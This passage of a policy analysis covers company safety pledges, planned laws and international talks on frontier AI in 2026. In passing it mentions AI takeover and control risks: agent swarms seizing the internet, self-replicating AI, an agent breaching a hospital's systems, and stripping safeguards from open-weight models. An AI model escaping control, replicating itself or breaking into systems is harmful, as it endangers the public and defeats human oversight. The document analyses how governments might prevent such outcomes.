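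The plan isn't law yet, and cash.ch expects a bill in early 2027. The government hasn't published a draft, a start date or the size of the penalties, and it hasn't defined a "frontier AI company", a "serious risk" or "rapidly". It also hasn't decided whether to limit how officials could use a company's reports against it. A parliamentary committee recommended such limits to encourage early reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for something similar. Without such limits, a company's lawyers might advise it to report as little as the law allows.

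Of the six duties, publishing a framework comes most directly from the companies' own practice. Piper Alderman traces all six to the letter the committee sent the prime minister in October, after the breach became known. So the companies had supplied part of the text, but only a failure of their voluntary reporting persuaded the government to use it.

The duties would cover any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, American or Chinese, which is an advantage over a club of companies. But it isn't clear whether a developer "operates" in Australia if Australians download its model from a website abroad, and the definition could determine whether the law applies to some of the strongest Chinese models.

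### A royal launch and postponed laws

A company promise is more likely to take the place of law if it sounds impressive and requires little of the company. The Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about AI, fit that description. King Charles III first gathered the companies at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, then ran confidential talks to refine the text. The King launched the principles on December 4 at a Buckingham Palace reception for technology executives, officials and academics.

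News reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* followed the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, while The National described firms backing an initiative. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) listed no signatories. It named Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose staff had contributed to the principles. The only company executive it quoted was George Osborne of OpenAI, who said "we welcome" them. By the foundation's account, the companies helped write the principles and at least one publicly endorsed them, but there is no sign that any signed.

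Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that the principles describe AI as vital to human progress, urge caution in developing the most advanced systems, and ask for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern the environment, work, education and a fair sharing of benefits. An inspector couldn't check whether a company follows most of these. The foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and it doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any consequence for a company that backs out.

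If such texts replaced law, it would probably be because people thought companies had promised more than they had. The reports of a signing show how easily that misunderstanding can arise. But there is little evidence that the principles have weakened the demand for regulation in Britain. Infobae reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed them in a BBC interview while arguing that companies can't go on deciding alone what happens. Four days before the launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for international rules.

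Britain has put off its own AI law for a different reason. The government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Company promises aren't the stated reason for the delay, but Britain could be left relying on them if the talks between states fail.

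The United States gives more support to the idea that company coordination substitutes for law, since the Trump administration has used the White House Accord where other governments are planning laws. The administration's AI task force has since given the companies deadlines of December 31 and January 31 for carrying out their promises, though LaCasse notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. But Trump had called fears about AI a hoax two weeks before signing, so the Accord is more likely a result of his reluctance to regulate than a cause of it. The Accord also hasn't ended the pressure on Congress. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote to Congress in December asking for a standalone AI regulator, and Anthropic and OpenAI have called for legislation.

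### Chinese developers and an American club

Chinese developers have made safety promises much like the Western ones. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the alliance's secretariat, so it is closer to the state than the Frontier Model Forum is. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and invest in safety research. A 2025 revision added international cooperation and frontier AI risks.

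The Seoul commitments require companies to set a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable and to publish a framework. The Chinese commitments require neither. Zhipu was among the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. None of the three was on METR's list of companies that had published a framework by early 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones.

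This record suggests that Chinese companies do not reject Western safety standards as such. They have joined broad agreements under which each company looks after its own models, but they are not part of the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority, where companies exchange secrets or plan common rules. American export controls would make it hard for them to take part even if they were invited.

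Some of the American companies' cooperation, such as the Forum's exchange of information about copied models, is aimed at Chinese rivals. The National reports that Amodei has also pushed for export controls, including a new measure to limit China's access to chips. A Chinese executive could reasonably suspect that a slowdown designed by Anthropic was meant to preserve an American lead. Resistance to an American bloc also comes from outside China. The chip measure is drawing opposition in the Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, and the Canadian company Cohere has complained about a cartel.

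### Can American companies coordinate without China?

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone can download and run them. The developers can't then recall a model or cut off users by closing their accounts, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. How much this undermines coordination among American companies depends on what those companies agree to do.

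| Agreement among American companies | What a strong open-weight model outside it changes |
|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks and other threats | Very little, because members still benefit from warnings about their own products |
| Use common tests | Very little, because testers can run the same tests on a downloaded model without asking anyone |
| Hold back dangerous abilities | The protection against misuse lasts only until an open model has the same ability |
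| Slow down together | The slowdown can last only about as long as the American lead |

Holding back a dangerous ability can still be worthwhile. Suppose American companies restrict a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and an open-weight model matches it about six months later, which is roughly ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead. If hospitals and power companies need four months to repair their systems, the restriction protects them until they finish. If they need a year, attackers will have a comparable model for the last six months of repairs.

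For loss of control, the calculation favors coordination more, because a careless outsider reduces the value of other companies' precautions but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, three poorly guarded models together created a risk of about 14 percent. If two of them belong to American companies and the third to a Chinese one, the American companies can lower the risk to 5 percent by eliminating their share, even if the Chinese company changes nothing.

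Open-weight releases could also weaken American safeguards through the competitor clauses. Releasing an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would nearly always meet the main condition in OpenAI's clause, a release without comparable safeguards. A company under commercial pressure could then cite the release as a reason to relax its own rules, and so could its American rivals.

American companies can probably keep up shared warnings and common tests even if Chinese developers don't take part. Limits on misuse would hold for months, which could be enough time to prepare defenses. A long slowdown would be the hardest to sustain, and only the Chinese government could do much to change that.

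### What governments would have to supply

The United States and China discussed AI twice in late 2026. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments gave different accounts:

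| Who | What they said the leaders agreed |
|---|---|
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed (he gave no details) |
| Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |
| The Chinese government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported the statements by Trump and the Chinese government. Voice of America reported Bessent's and added that the agreement he described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The accounts from Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government are compatible, but none includes a duty for companies, such as a limit on which models an AI lab in Hangzhou or San Francisco may train.

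Even so, Trump's position had moved. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The incident channel could also help companies before any treaty exists. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the developer would need a quick way to explain that it was an accident and not an attack by the US government. OpenAI's email to an Australian inbox shows what can happen when companies improvise.

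The companies have accepted that some limits need governments. According to a passage of the Dumfries House Principles that Infobae attributes to *The Guardian*, absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. Company employees helped write the Principles. Amodei also asks governments for help with antitrust law and for a deal with China. The evidence that company arrangements need state backing is strongest for restraint that costs money or market share. The Forum's exchange of threat information is the main evidence that not all coordination needs such backing.

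Britain has the most specific plan for an agreement among states. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. Burnham proposed the idea in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which leaders would agree at their summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

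- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checking and openness about risk resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised by accepting embedded evaluators, so the compact could turn company practice into an international rule. But the guardrails don't limit how fast or how far anyone develops AI. Even if all 21 G20 members signed the compact, including the United States, the EU and China, it could still fail the Centre for Future Generations' test for a global agreement, which requires a binding limit on development.

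Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain's plan needs the support of the United States and China. It also needs the consent of a technology industry with the power of a nation-state, according to a Politico analysis summarized in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. British officials talk of a "coalition of the willing", which could start without the superpowers. Without the United States, the coalition would include few frontier developers, but its members could require companies to follow their rules in order to sell in their markets, as the EU has done.

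British officials depend on companies' cooperation too. In September Burnham argued that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). But so far he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation. Without a law, the institute tests a model only if its developer agrees. Developers would also have to agree to the coordinated evaluations that Britain and Canada said in October they would explore (Cabinet Office, 2026, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*).

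The timetable is another difficulty. Burnham himself warned that waiting until the Manchester summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027, two months before the summit. The AI Security Institute says it is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), but it plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

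Companies could start using those standards in 2027 without waiting for a treaty, which would give the leaders in Manchester some evidence of whether the standards work. Chinese developers might also find it easier to adopt a text from the G20, where their government has a seat, than one from a standards body that three American companies control.
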